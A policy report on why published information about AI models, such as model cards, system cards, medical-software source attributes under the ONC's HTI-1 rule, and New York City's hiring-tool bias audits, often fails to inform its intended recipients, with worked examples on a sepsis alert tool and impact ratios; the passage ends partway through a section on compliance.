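# When published information about AI models fails to inform the people it is meant for

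## What is disclosed about AI models, and what it takes to inform someone

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. Most people who use, buy or are affected by a model cannot examine it themselves. They rely on disclosures, meaning information that a model's maker, user or auditor publishes or hands over so that others can judge the model. A disclosure's recipient is the person or body it is meant for, whether or not they open it. Some recipients get only the main points, through an intermediary such as a journalist, an analyst or a purchasing office.

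Five kinds of disclosure matter most here. In the table, "downstream developer" means someone who builds a product on a model that another party made.

| Disclosure | What it contains | Who writes it | Main recipients | Their decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model card | One model's intended uses, test results and limitations, under set headings | The developer, or whoever publishes a modified version | Downstream developers, purchasing offices | Whether the model suits a particular use |
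| System card | A longer account of a new model's abilities and safety tests | The AI company releasing the model | Regulators, outside researchers, business customers | Whether the release is safe enough, and under what conditions to use it |
| Risk report | A periodic assessment of the dangers of all a company's models together | The AI company | Regulators, outside reviewers, the company's own leaders | Whether the safeguards justify carrying on |
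| Reasoning trace | The text a model writes before its answer, in full or as a summary | The model; the company chooses how much to show | The user who asked | Whether to rely on this answer |
| Audit report | How someone tested a system, and what they found | Someone other than the system's developer or user | Buyers, regulators, people the system makes decisions about | Whether to buy, correct, stop or challenge the system |

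Unlike the other disclosures, a reasoning trace is not written by a person and concerns a single answer. A risk report can cover models that a company uses only internally, because it is not tied to a release. Audit reports vary with the auditor. In 2026 California adopted laws that the governor's office describes as the first US standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

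### Where model cards and system cards came from

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They complained that people discovered a model's failures only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets with test results under different conditions, but machine learning models came with nothing comparable.

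The proposed remedy was a one- to two-page record with nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues cared most about the results. They wanted developers to report performance separately for each relevant group of people, and for combinations such as age and skin type, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups. They wrote two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and another for one that detects toxic comments.

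They also listed seven kinds of reader, from machine learning practitioners and policymakers to people affected by a model who might use the card "to pursue remedies". It is hard to serve all of them in two pages, and later supporters of model cards have not agreed on who the reader is. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration collected public comments on the subject for *AI System Disclosures* (2024). In those comments, Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, had a model's prospective user in mind. The Association for Computing Machinery wrote of experts and trained members of the community, and Mozilla of regulators opening an investigation. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted a similar document, the AI service card, to suit the "average person".

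Mitchell and colleagues' sample cards each describe a model that does one task. Developers now post general-purpose models on public platforms, where other people modify them and post the modified versions. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 developers who document such models and found them unsure what to report, how to measure it, and whose job it was.

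The term "system card" has changed meaning. In 2022, Meta used it for a description of how several models and other software work together on one task, such as choosing which posts to show. The reason for describing the whole system was that a model's effects depend on what surrounds it. OpenAI made the same argument to the NTIA, citing use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Leading AI companies now use the term for the long safety report they publish with a new model.

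### Withholding information and failing to inform

A company can leave people uninformed by withholding information. The NTIA gives the example of Meta, whose card for its first LLaMA language model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta said only that it used a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware or training method in its technical report on the model.

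Information can also be public without informing the people it is meant for. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* that technical reports on models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 can exceed 50 pages of dense technical language, which suits few readers other than AI researchers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told the NTIA that long model cards, system cards and audit results were "incredibly important" but not serving users or affected communities.

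When developers withhold information, the remedy is pressure or legal compulsion. Neither helps a reader who already has the document and can't use it, and both may make things worse by adding pages. From here on, this report covers published information that fails to inform. In practice, the two problems can be hard to tell apart. The NTIA observed that when every developer picks its own headings, a reader can't tell whether a gap means that the developer is hiding something or that it doesn't know.

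### Five steps from publication to use

A disclosure changes someone's decision only if five things happen in turn. One of the sample warnings that Mitchell and colleagues suggested for a model card, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", can illustrate them. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one, and 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. Suppose a newspaper's web editor wants software to filter abusive reader comments, and one candidate model's card carries this warning.

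1. She finds the card. She won't if the model comes inside a vendor's package and the vendor never links to it.
2. She reads it, at least as far as the warning.
3. She understands it. If she takes tokens for characters, she will think that the limit is a line or two of text and that most comments clear it.
4. She can judge from it. For that she has to know how long her readers' comments usually are and how badly the model does on short ones. The warning by itself gives her neither.
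5. She can act on it. If the paper has already signed a contract for the year and nobody will reopen it, her correct conclusion changes nothing.

A failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. If the card never reaches the editor, a clearer definition of "token" or a table of error rates on short comments won't help. If only one in twenty recipients finds the document, even perfect writing can't help more than one in twenty. Losses also add up when no single step goes badly. If four in five recipients get through each step, only about a third get through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Anyone who wants to improve a disclosure should therefore first find out where its recipients drop out, which is often earlier than its author thinks.

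The editor doesn't have to take every step herself. The vendor might read the card and set the filter to send short comments to a human moderator. The disclosure would then have worked even though she never saw the warning. But an intermediary might also neither act on the warning nor pass it on.

The five steps don't capture one benefit of documentation. Winecoff and Bogen note that writing it may lead developers to notice a risk and change the model, even if no outsider reads the result. That is a reason to keep writing cards, but a poor defence of a card that a company presents as information for the public.

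### What the law requires companies to publish

Two sets of rules now require developers to disclose information about their most general models. Narrower rules, such as a US health rule on predictive tools in medical-record software, cover particular uses.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

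*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, sets specific disclosure duties. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer must have a transparency report on its website that gives the site's address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage such risks. A model card or system card that includes the required items counts as a transparency report.

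A frontier developer below the revenue line can therefore comply without publishing any test results. For developers above the line, the required assessments cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The assessments don't have to cover the everyday errors that worried Mitchell and colleagues or the newspaper editor's question about short comments. Developers may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what they removed and why. The law also requires them to publish "clearly and conspicuously", which helps readers find the document but leaves the other four steps to the developer.

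Policymakers may be the most important audience for disclosures under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement the law, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The three differ on outside checks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), California's legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, while Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory. The federal government opposes such state laws, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them.

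The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, includes a *Model Documentation Form*, and the European Commission presents the code's transparency chapter as one way for providers to show that they comply. The form is not for the public. It specifies which items are for downstream providers, national authorities or the Commission's AI Office. Model providers give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request, but the authorities get theirs only when the AI Office asks. The public must get a summary of the content used in training, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

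The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

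The form has one clear advantage over SB 53's list of contents because it specifies a recipient for each item. The code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) also gives a reason for informing downstream providers, who need "a good understanding of the models and their capabilities" to build the models into products and to meet their own legal duties. Counting completed forms would not show a regulator whether the forms give providers that understanding.

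### Two views of mandated disclosure

Long before AI, lawmakers required disclosures about loans, food, medical treatment and much else, and scholars disagree about whether mandatory disclosure can work at all.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure fails as a method. They mean rules that require a specialist, such as a lender or a doctor, to give information to an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar and complicated decision. For such a rule to work, lawmakers must pick the right facts, the specialist must present them well, and the person must read, understand and use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think at least one of these steps nearly always fails. One document often holds more than a person can take in, and even a short one competes for attention with the others that arrive that week.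 Many people would also rather not study the decision at all. In the professors' view, simpler wording doesn't solve the problem, because the decision itself stays complicated. They also argue that disclosure rules look cheap and offend few people, so lawmakers tend to answer each failure by requiring more disclosure.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who study public policy, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They agree that many disclosure rules achieve little, but argue that the successful ones fit information into the routines of people who can act on it, when and where they already make a choice. They add that the organisation disclosing the information must notice that people are choosing differently and have a reason to improve. Their standard example is the hygiene grade in the window of a Los Angeles restaurant, which diners see before they go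 in. The owner notices if diners leave because of it.

The main question is how many decisions resemble the diner's. Hers is frequent and easy to reverse, and one letter covers most of what she needs. Choosing a general-purpose AI model is not much like this, because no single grade could cover everything people do with one, and changing models after building a product on one may be expensive. But many recipients of AI disclosures are also unlike Ben-Shahar and Schneider's borrower or patient. Downstream developers comparing models and purchasing offices with checklists read documents as part of the job and can often choose something else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument looks strongest for members of the public who use a chatbot or face an automated decision, and weakest for these professionals.

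There is little direct evidence on AI documentation, and it does not settle the dispute. Winecoff and Bogen found 37 proposed methods of documenting AI but only 21 studies with relevant empirical findings. Those studies gave mixed support to the idea that documentation leads to better decisions. Winecoff and Bogen also concluded that no single form of document can serve every group equally well, so an author has to decide who the document is for before deciding what to write.

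## Deciding who a disclosure is for: model cards for medical AI

Since January 2025, a US rule has required makers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026. The government said it dropped the requirement partly because doctors and nurses don't read the information. Opponents of the change replied that doctors and nurses were never the main readers.

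### What the rule required

The regulator is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Since 2010 it has run a certification programme for electronic health records, the software hospitals and clinics use to store notes, test results and prescriptions. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. Nearly all non-federal general hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based physicians use certified software.

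Much of this software now includes predictive tools. A sepsis alert, for example, uses a patient's vital signs and lab results to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. ONC published a rule on such tools, HTI-1, in January 2024, and it took effect that March, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*. Developers had until the end of 2024 to update their products.

ONC calls the 31 facts source attributes, or an AI "model card". A blog post on medical AI, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), lists what they cover: who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, the data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. According to ONC in the Federal Register (2025), its 2012 requirements already made certified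 software display a source or citation for decision support drawn from published evidence, so a doctor could see where a recommendation came from. A model that has learned from patient records has no guideline to cite, so HTI-1 called for an account of how the developer made and tested it.

The record software had to "directly display" the attributes for end users to review, according to a summary by the American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA, 2024). The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a membership body for health technology, says that a limited group of users at each hospital could also write or revise attributes. A hospital that had tested a tool on its own patients could presumably add the result. The software also had to be able to export feedback data about decision support. HIMSS lists the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location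 and any comment, none of which shows whether anyone opened the attributes.

ONC expected hospitals to use the information to choose more accurate tools. It estimated that for sepsis alone, better choices could save up to $3 billion over ten years.

### Why the regulator removed it

ONC proposed to withdraw the requirement on December 29, 2025, as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. It first cited a January 2025 executive order that required agencies to review their actions under President Biden's revoked order on AI. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the attributes more than six months before Biden's order, but said that many of its aims had matched the order's. It also gave four other grounds.

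1. Developers had reported that most clinical users lack the time or the technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. ONC added that it had no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" one. It also had none that the attributes had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.
2. The expected savings had not appeared. ONC had found no published research showing that the attributes improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.
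3. The rule bound developers of certified software but not the many other companies selling similar tools, and ONC lacked the authority to treat them all alike.
4. Developers said that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation.

Only the first two grounds concern whether the disclosure informed anyone, so the other two would apply even if every doctor read every attribute.

The developers' report in the first ground comes from a letter that the EHR Association, the trade body for record-software developers, sent to ONC in April 2025. Its members had an interest in ending the duty to write the attributes, which was then three and a half months old. They were also well placed to know, since they build the screens where the attributes appear. But ONC's proposal cites no count of how often users opened the attributes.

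The final rule came out on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had retreated on much of the package. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still removed the source attributes, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The EHR Association (2026) said of the whole package that it was pleased ONC had "finalized a number of recommendations raised by our Association".

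A large majority of the public comments on the attributes opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but held that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also held that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all of the rule's changes.

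### What hospitals told California

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, had opposed the proposal in a February 27 letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). His office had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they deal with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they buy. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how vendors built their models because vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this made the results fairer.

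Bonta took this as evidence of demand for source attributes, and added that providers had told his office how important it was for vendors to give them understandable and comprehensive information. If some providers struggle with model cards, he argued, ONC should improve the cards. He also rejected the complaint about unequal treatment, arguing that so many hospitals use certified software that a standard for it affects the whole industry, and that ONC should not lower that standard to match companies it can't regulate.

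The hospitals' answers are harder to interpret than Bonta's letter suggests, because he does not date them and his inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply the attributes. Answers given before 2025 would describe the problem that HTI-1 was meant to solve, while later ones would suggest that showing 31 attributes on a screen had not solved it. Either way, the answers do not show that hospitals would use the information they say they lack.

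Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% rated transparency about AI as important. Support was especially high for publishing a model's limitations and risks and for testing it for bias in real use. But the members included technology companies, academics and professional services firms as well as health systems, and they had joined an organisation devoted to responsible AI. More importantly, the survey measured opinion, and people can sincerely think a disclosure is important and never open it.

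According to Bonta, the coalition also deployed its own model card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. These deployments are better evidence of demand than the survey, because putting a card into use takes work, but they don't show who in those systems reads the card or what they do differently afterwards.

His most specific argument is that ONC's final rule relies on the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to protect patients, while ending developers' duty to supply information that hospitals need to comply with those regulations. Section 1557 bars health providers from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. Its regulations also require providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use inputs that measure those characteristics. A hospital can't do that without knowing a tool's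 inputs, which the source attributes described. It can still ask the developer, but the developer may refuse. This matters more because, as Nonalgorithmic notes, many tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

### Bedside readers and committee readers

Some commenters on HTI-5 argued that ONC had looked at the wrong readers. They said the real readers of a medical model card are the governance, purchasing and safety teams that decide which tools a hospital uses. Nonalgorithmic, which makes the same argument, accepts that few clinicians read the attributes at the bedside. It describes the attributes as evidence that a hospital's AI committee could ask for before a tool went live, and as a record it could later use to check the vendor's promises.

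ONC's own account of HTI-1 allows for both readers. According to the proposal in the Federal Register, the original assumption was that hospitals and health professionals would value the attributes "when deciding whether to implement or use a DSI" (a decision support intervention, the rule's term for such tools). Implementing and using are separate decisions. A committee may spend weeks on a single decision about whether to switch on a sepsis alert, while a nurse decides many times a shift, usually within minutes, whether to act on one. She probably wouldn't stop to read about the composition of the training data, and nothing in the dispute suggests that she should.

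The developers' observation that clinicians lack time is therefore weak evidence about committees. ONC did mention administrators when it said it had no evidence of anyone opening an attribute, but it also had no evidence that administrators ignored them. The rule's design may have added to the confusion, because displaying attributes to end users inside the software suits someone who already has the tool. A committee still choosing between two vendors may not have access to either product, and would need the same information in a document it could read before signing.

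### What missing records can prove

ONC's lack of evidence that hospitals use the attributes is a reason to doubt that they do only to the extent that use would have produced public evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that hospitals use them. If use had a 90% chance of leaving a public trace within a year, finding no trace should lower their estimate to about 9%. If that chance was only 10%, their estimate should fall only to about 47%.

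The second case looks closer to the truth. Hospital committees don't usually publish their minutes, and developers and hospitals hold any logs of who opened which screen. ONC published its proposal just under a year after the duty began. Hospitals choose a sepsis tool once every few years, so many would have had no reason to consult the attributes in that time. A researcher who started a study in January 2025 would have struggled to publish it before the proposal came out.

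It is more telling that supporters offered no examples. Bonta's letter describes no hospital that rejected a tool, or tested it more carefully, because of an attribute, though he had strong reasons to include one and his office had been talking to hospitals for years. ONC did not have to prove that nobody used the attributes. It had justified the duty by forecasting benefits, and a regulator can reasonably ask whether they have arrived. But a year was too short to tell, and ONC did not publish the data that would have helped.

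ONC had usage data for another feature. In the same proposal, it argued that certified software no longer needed a separate criterion for reconciling medication lists, because clinicians used the function routinely. It cited 2024 counts from three large developers' tests of their products in real use. Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million problems. Each month, clinicians using Oracle Health's software had added about 491,000 outside medications and rejected 2.69 million. Developers that can count rejected medications can probably also count how often users open a source attribute page.

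The government has also been cutting back the ways such counts could reach the public. A fact sheet on the proposal, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists plans to reduce reporting of real-world tests. According to the fact sheet, ONC has since April 2025 enforced only one of the measures in a separate scheme for reporting how people use certified software.

### Records that would settle the question

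Counting how often staff open a tool's attributes is useful, but the resulting rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a hospital has 40 predictive tools that raise 100,000 alerts a year, and five committee members each open every tool's attributes once, at its annual review. That makes 200 openings, or one for every 500 alerts. An analyst could truthfully report that staff almost never consult the attributes, even though the committee consulted them for every decision it made. Analysts should compare the number of openings with the number of tools the hospital considered, and show clinicians and committee members separately.

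The number of times a page was opened also doesn't show whether a reader understood it or acted differently as a result. Four kinds of record together would come close to showing this.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would show | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openings of the attribute page, by job and date | Developers and hospitals | Whether anyone looks, and whether they look before a tool goes live | Copies that one reader emails to the rest of a committee |
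| Committee papers and purchasing files | Hospitals | Whether the attributes reached the people deciding | Whether those people understood them |
| Tools refused, retested or switched off, with reasons | Hospitals | Whether an attribute changed a decision | Cases where an attribute rightly confirmed a choice |
| Similar decisions made without the attributes | Researchers, from several hospitals | Whether committees would have chosen the same way anyway | Other differences between the hospitals |

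If these records showed that at most hospitals nobody had looked at the attributes before a tool went live, and that purchasing files contained no copies, ONC would have been right about committees as well as clinicians. If committee staff had opened the attributes for most new tools and cited them in some refusals, ONC would have been right about clinicians but wrong to end the duty. If committees had read the attributes carefully and still chosen the same tools as everyone else, that would be a reason to change what the attributes contain.

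The end of the duty makes the comparison in the table's last row easier, because some developers will probably keep supplying attributes and others will stop. But hospitals that insist on attributes in their contracts probably already check tools closely, so they would look better than the rest even if the attributes made no difference. A fairer study would compare similar hospitals whose developers made different choices, and measure each hospital's decisions before and after December 2026.

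### Naming the recipient, the decision, the moment and the item

The argument over HTI-5 would have been easier to settle if HTI-1 had specified who should use each attribute and for what. An author can do this before writing, by filling in one sentence: *this person will decide this, at this moment, and this piece of information could change the answer.*

1. **Recipient.** Name a job, such as "the pharmacist on the AI committee". "Users" is too broad, since it covers both the nurse and the committee.
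2. **Decision.** Name a choice with at least two options that the person has the authority to take. If the hospital's head office has already chosen the tool, the local committee may be able to decide only the alert settings.
3. **Moment.** Find the last point at which the choice is still open, and make sure the information arrives before it.
4. **Item.** Write down two realistic values that the piece of information could take, and what the recipient would do in each case. If the answer is the same for every realistic value, the item doesn't belong in the version for this recipient.

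A case that Bonta cites shows how the last step works. In 2019 researchers reported in *Science* on an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of medical need. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Knowing what the model predicted could have changed a buyer's decision. A committee that read "future cost" instead of "future illness" would have had reason to ask whether cost tracks illness equally well in all its patients. Removing race from the inputs, as some Californian hospitals had done with their tools, would not have revealed the problem.

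An item on a model card can also matter for one tool and be useless for another. Who paid for a sepsis model may make little difference to a committee that has good test results. It matters much more in WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states where AI vendors review requests to approve treatment, because the vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that clinician review raised this to 84%.

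### One hospital choosing a sepsis tool

A hypothetical hospital admits 20,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them (5%) develop sepsis. Its AI committee is deciding whether to buy a tool that alerts nurses to patients at risk. The committee meets in March, and the contract is due to be signed in April.

Before reading anything from the developer, the committee asks what would make it reject the tool. The critical-care doctor wants it to catch at least 70% of sepsis cases. The nursing manager says her staff can respond to about eight alerts a day and will start to ignore them if there are more. The committee therefore needs to know the tool's sensitivity (the share of sepsis patients for whom it raises an alert) and specificity (the share of other patients for whom it raises none), both measured at the alert setting the committee would use.

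The developer reports 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at the hospitals whose records it used to build the tool. A test at hospitals not involved in building it found 50% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Assuming at most one alert per patient, the committee can work out what each pair of figures would mean for its own wards.

| | Developer's figures | Outside test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis cases caught, of 1,000 | 800 | 500 |
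| False alerts, among 19,000 other patients | 1,900 | 2,850 |
| Alerts per day | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 15% |
| Meets both limits? | Yes | No |

The outside test result is the item that could change this decision. With only the developer's figures, the committee would buy a tool that it would reject if it knew that result. Hospitals have reason to worry about this. Bonta's letter cites a 2021 study in which Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used commercial sepsis model on hospital patients. It also cites a 2022 news report that Epic had overhauled its sepsis algorithm after criticism over faulty alarms.

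Some common ways of reporting performance wouldn't help the committee. Overall accuracy is misleading when the condition is rare, since a tool that never raised an alert would be correct for 95% of this hospital's patients. Developers often report the area under the curve, which is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen sepsis patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. This is useful for comparing models, but nobody can calculate the number of alerts per day from it.

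The list of inputs might also change the committee's mind. If the inputs include orders for antibiotics, some alerts may arrive only after a doctor has already suspected an infection and begun treatment. The tool would then score well in a test but give the staff little warning. The committee should ask how many of the cases the tool caught were still untreated at the time.

Other people at the same hospital need different information about the same tool, and at different times.

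| Recipient | Decision | Moment | Item that could change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI committee | Whether to buy the tool, and at which alert setting | March meeting, before signature | Sensitivity and specificity from an outside test |
| Compliance officer | Whether the tool needs a discrimination review | Before it goes live, and after each update | Whether its inputs include race, sex, age or disability |
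| Ward nurse | Whether to examine this patient now or finish another task first | When the alert appears | How often alerts are right on this ward, and which patients the tool is unsuited to |
| Safety team | Whether to keep, adjust or switch off the tool | Quarterly review | Current results beside those promised at purchase |

The developer can supply what the committee and the compliance officer need. The nurse needs to know the share of alerts that are correct, which has to come from the hospital's own records because it depends on how common sepsis is on her ward. This figure also has to fit beside the alert, perhaps as "about 1 in 3 of these alerts is sepsis". The full set of attributes can still go behind a link for the specialist who prepares the committee's papers.

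After December 28 the hospital will have to get the information itself. Nonalgorithmic advises requiring the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every update. This hospital can do that in March, while it can still choose another supplier, though developers may be less willing to agree when the hospital is small. If the developer has no outside test to offer, the committee can ask for a three-month trial in which the tool runs on current patients and records its alerts without showing them to staff. The trial would include about 250 sepsis cases, enough to estimate the tool's sensitivity to within about six percentage points.

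## Getting a disclosure to the people it concerns: New York's audits of hiring tools

Job applicants, unlike a hospital committee choosing a vendor, can rarely ask for test results beforehand, and many don't know that software will score them. New York City tried to help them with Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Since July 2023, employers who use certain hiring software have had to publish audits of it. Researchers who looked for these audits found few, and an ordinary applicant would probably find fewer.

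### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion. Such a tool is software that uses AI or statistical modelling to score, rank or classify people. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties for these employers.

1. **Audit.** Every year, an independent auditor must test whether the tool favours people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity.
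2. **Public summary.** The employer must post a summary of the latest audit "clearly and conspicuously" on its website.
3. **Notice.** The employer must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

Employers can include the notice with the job advertisement or send it to applicants by email or post. Sources differ on what an applicant can do next. DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process or an accommodation. According to Wright and colleagues, applicants can ask for human review, but employers don't have to provide it unless another law requires them to, for example because of a disability. On that reading, applicants who object to the software may only be sure of avoiding it if they don't apply.

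The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law requires employers to report differences between groups but doesn't limit how large they can be, so a bad audit result doesn't violate it.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software passes 80 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

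US agencies have used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. Employers and their lawyers know the rule well, though it isn't the legal standard for discrimination and Local Law 144 doesn't mention it.

A good ratio doesn't show that a tool chooses good candidates. If the employer replaced its software with a lottery that passed 40% of applicants, about 80 men and 80 women would get through. The ratio would be near 1 even though the lottery ignored everything in the applications. An applicant therefore can't learn from the ratio whether the software can recognise her experience.

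The city's rules let auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found test data in 16% of the reports they collected. In some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. A ratio calculated from such scores does not measure anything about the tool.

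Audits of real applicants can also miss disparities. When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, but employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose 100 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women score above the median, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 40 scorers, and 30 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

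Many applicants also don't state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and they calculated how much the gaps could change the published ratios. In the first example, suppose the tool also scored 50 people who hadn't given their sex, and all of them were women. If they all failed, the women's selection rate would be 60 out of 250, or 24%, and their ratio would fall to 0.60. If they all passed, the rate would be 44% and the ratio 1.10. In the worst case for each group, 70% of the published ratios that the researchers could test this way might be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the people with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

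Even when an audit is complete, the ratio on an employer's website may include few or none of its own applicants, because auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues thought these reports likely included results from the same analyses.

### What 155 student investigators found

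In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues, a team from Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, recruited 155 Cornell students to search as a determined applicant might. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' submissions. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, then emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

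Among 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

These counts could be too low or too high. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to people who apply. The researchers drew their sample from a list to which they had added employers whose audits they already knew about, so the 5% of employers with a report is probably higher than the true share among similar employers. Most of the others on the list were companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so the results are weak evidence of how restaurants or warehouses behave.

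The students often ran out of time without finding anything. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report. Employers that had published something put it in the website's footer, in a list of careers questions, behind a drop-down menu or in a PDF, often next to privacy notices, diversity reports and audits of pay. The researchers had told students to record anything that might count, and only 31% of the possible audit reports the students submitted were real. In some of the supposed notices, the company said it did *not* use automated tools. One employer posted a bias audit beneath a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its software.

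Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months on the websites of employers, software vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. One productive method, which few applicants would think of, was to find a report on an auditor's website and then look there for others. The researchers also had to save copies, because some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

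### Null compliance

Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, so the Cornell study can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

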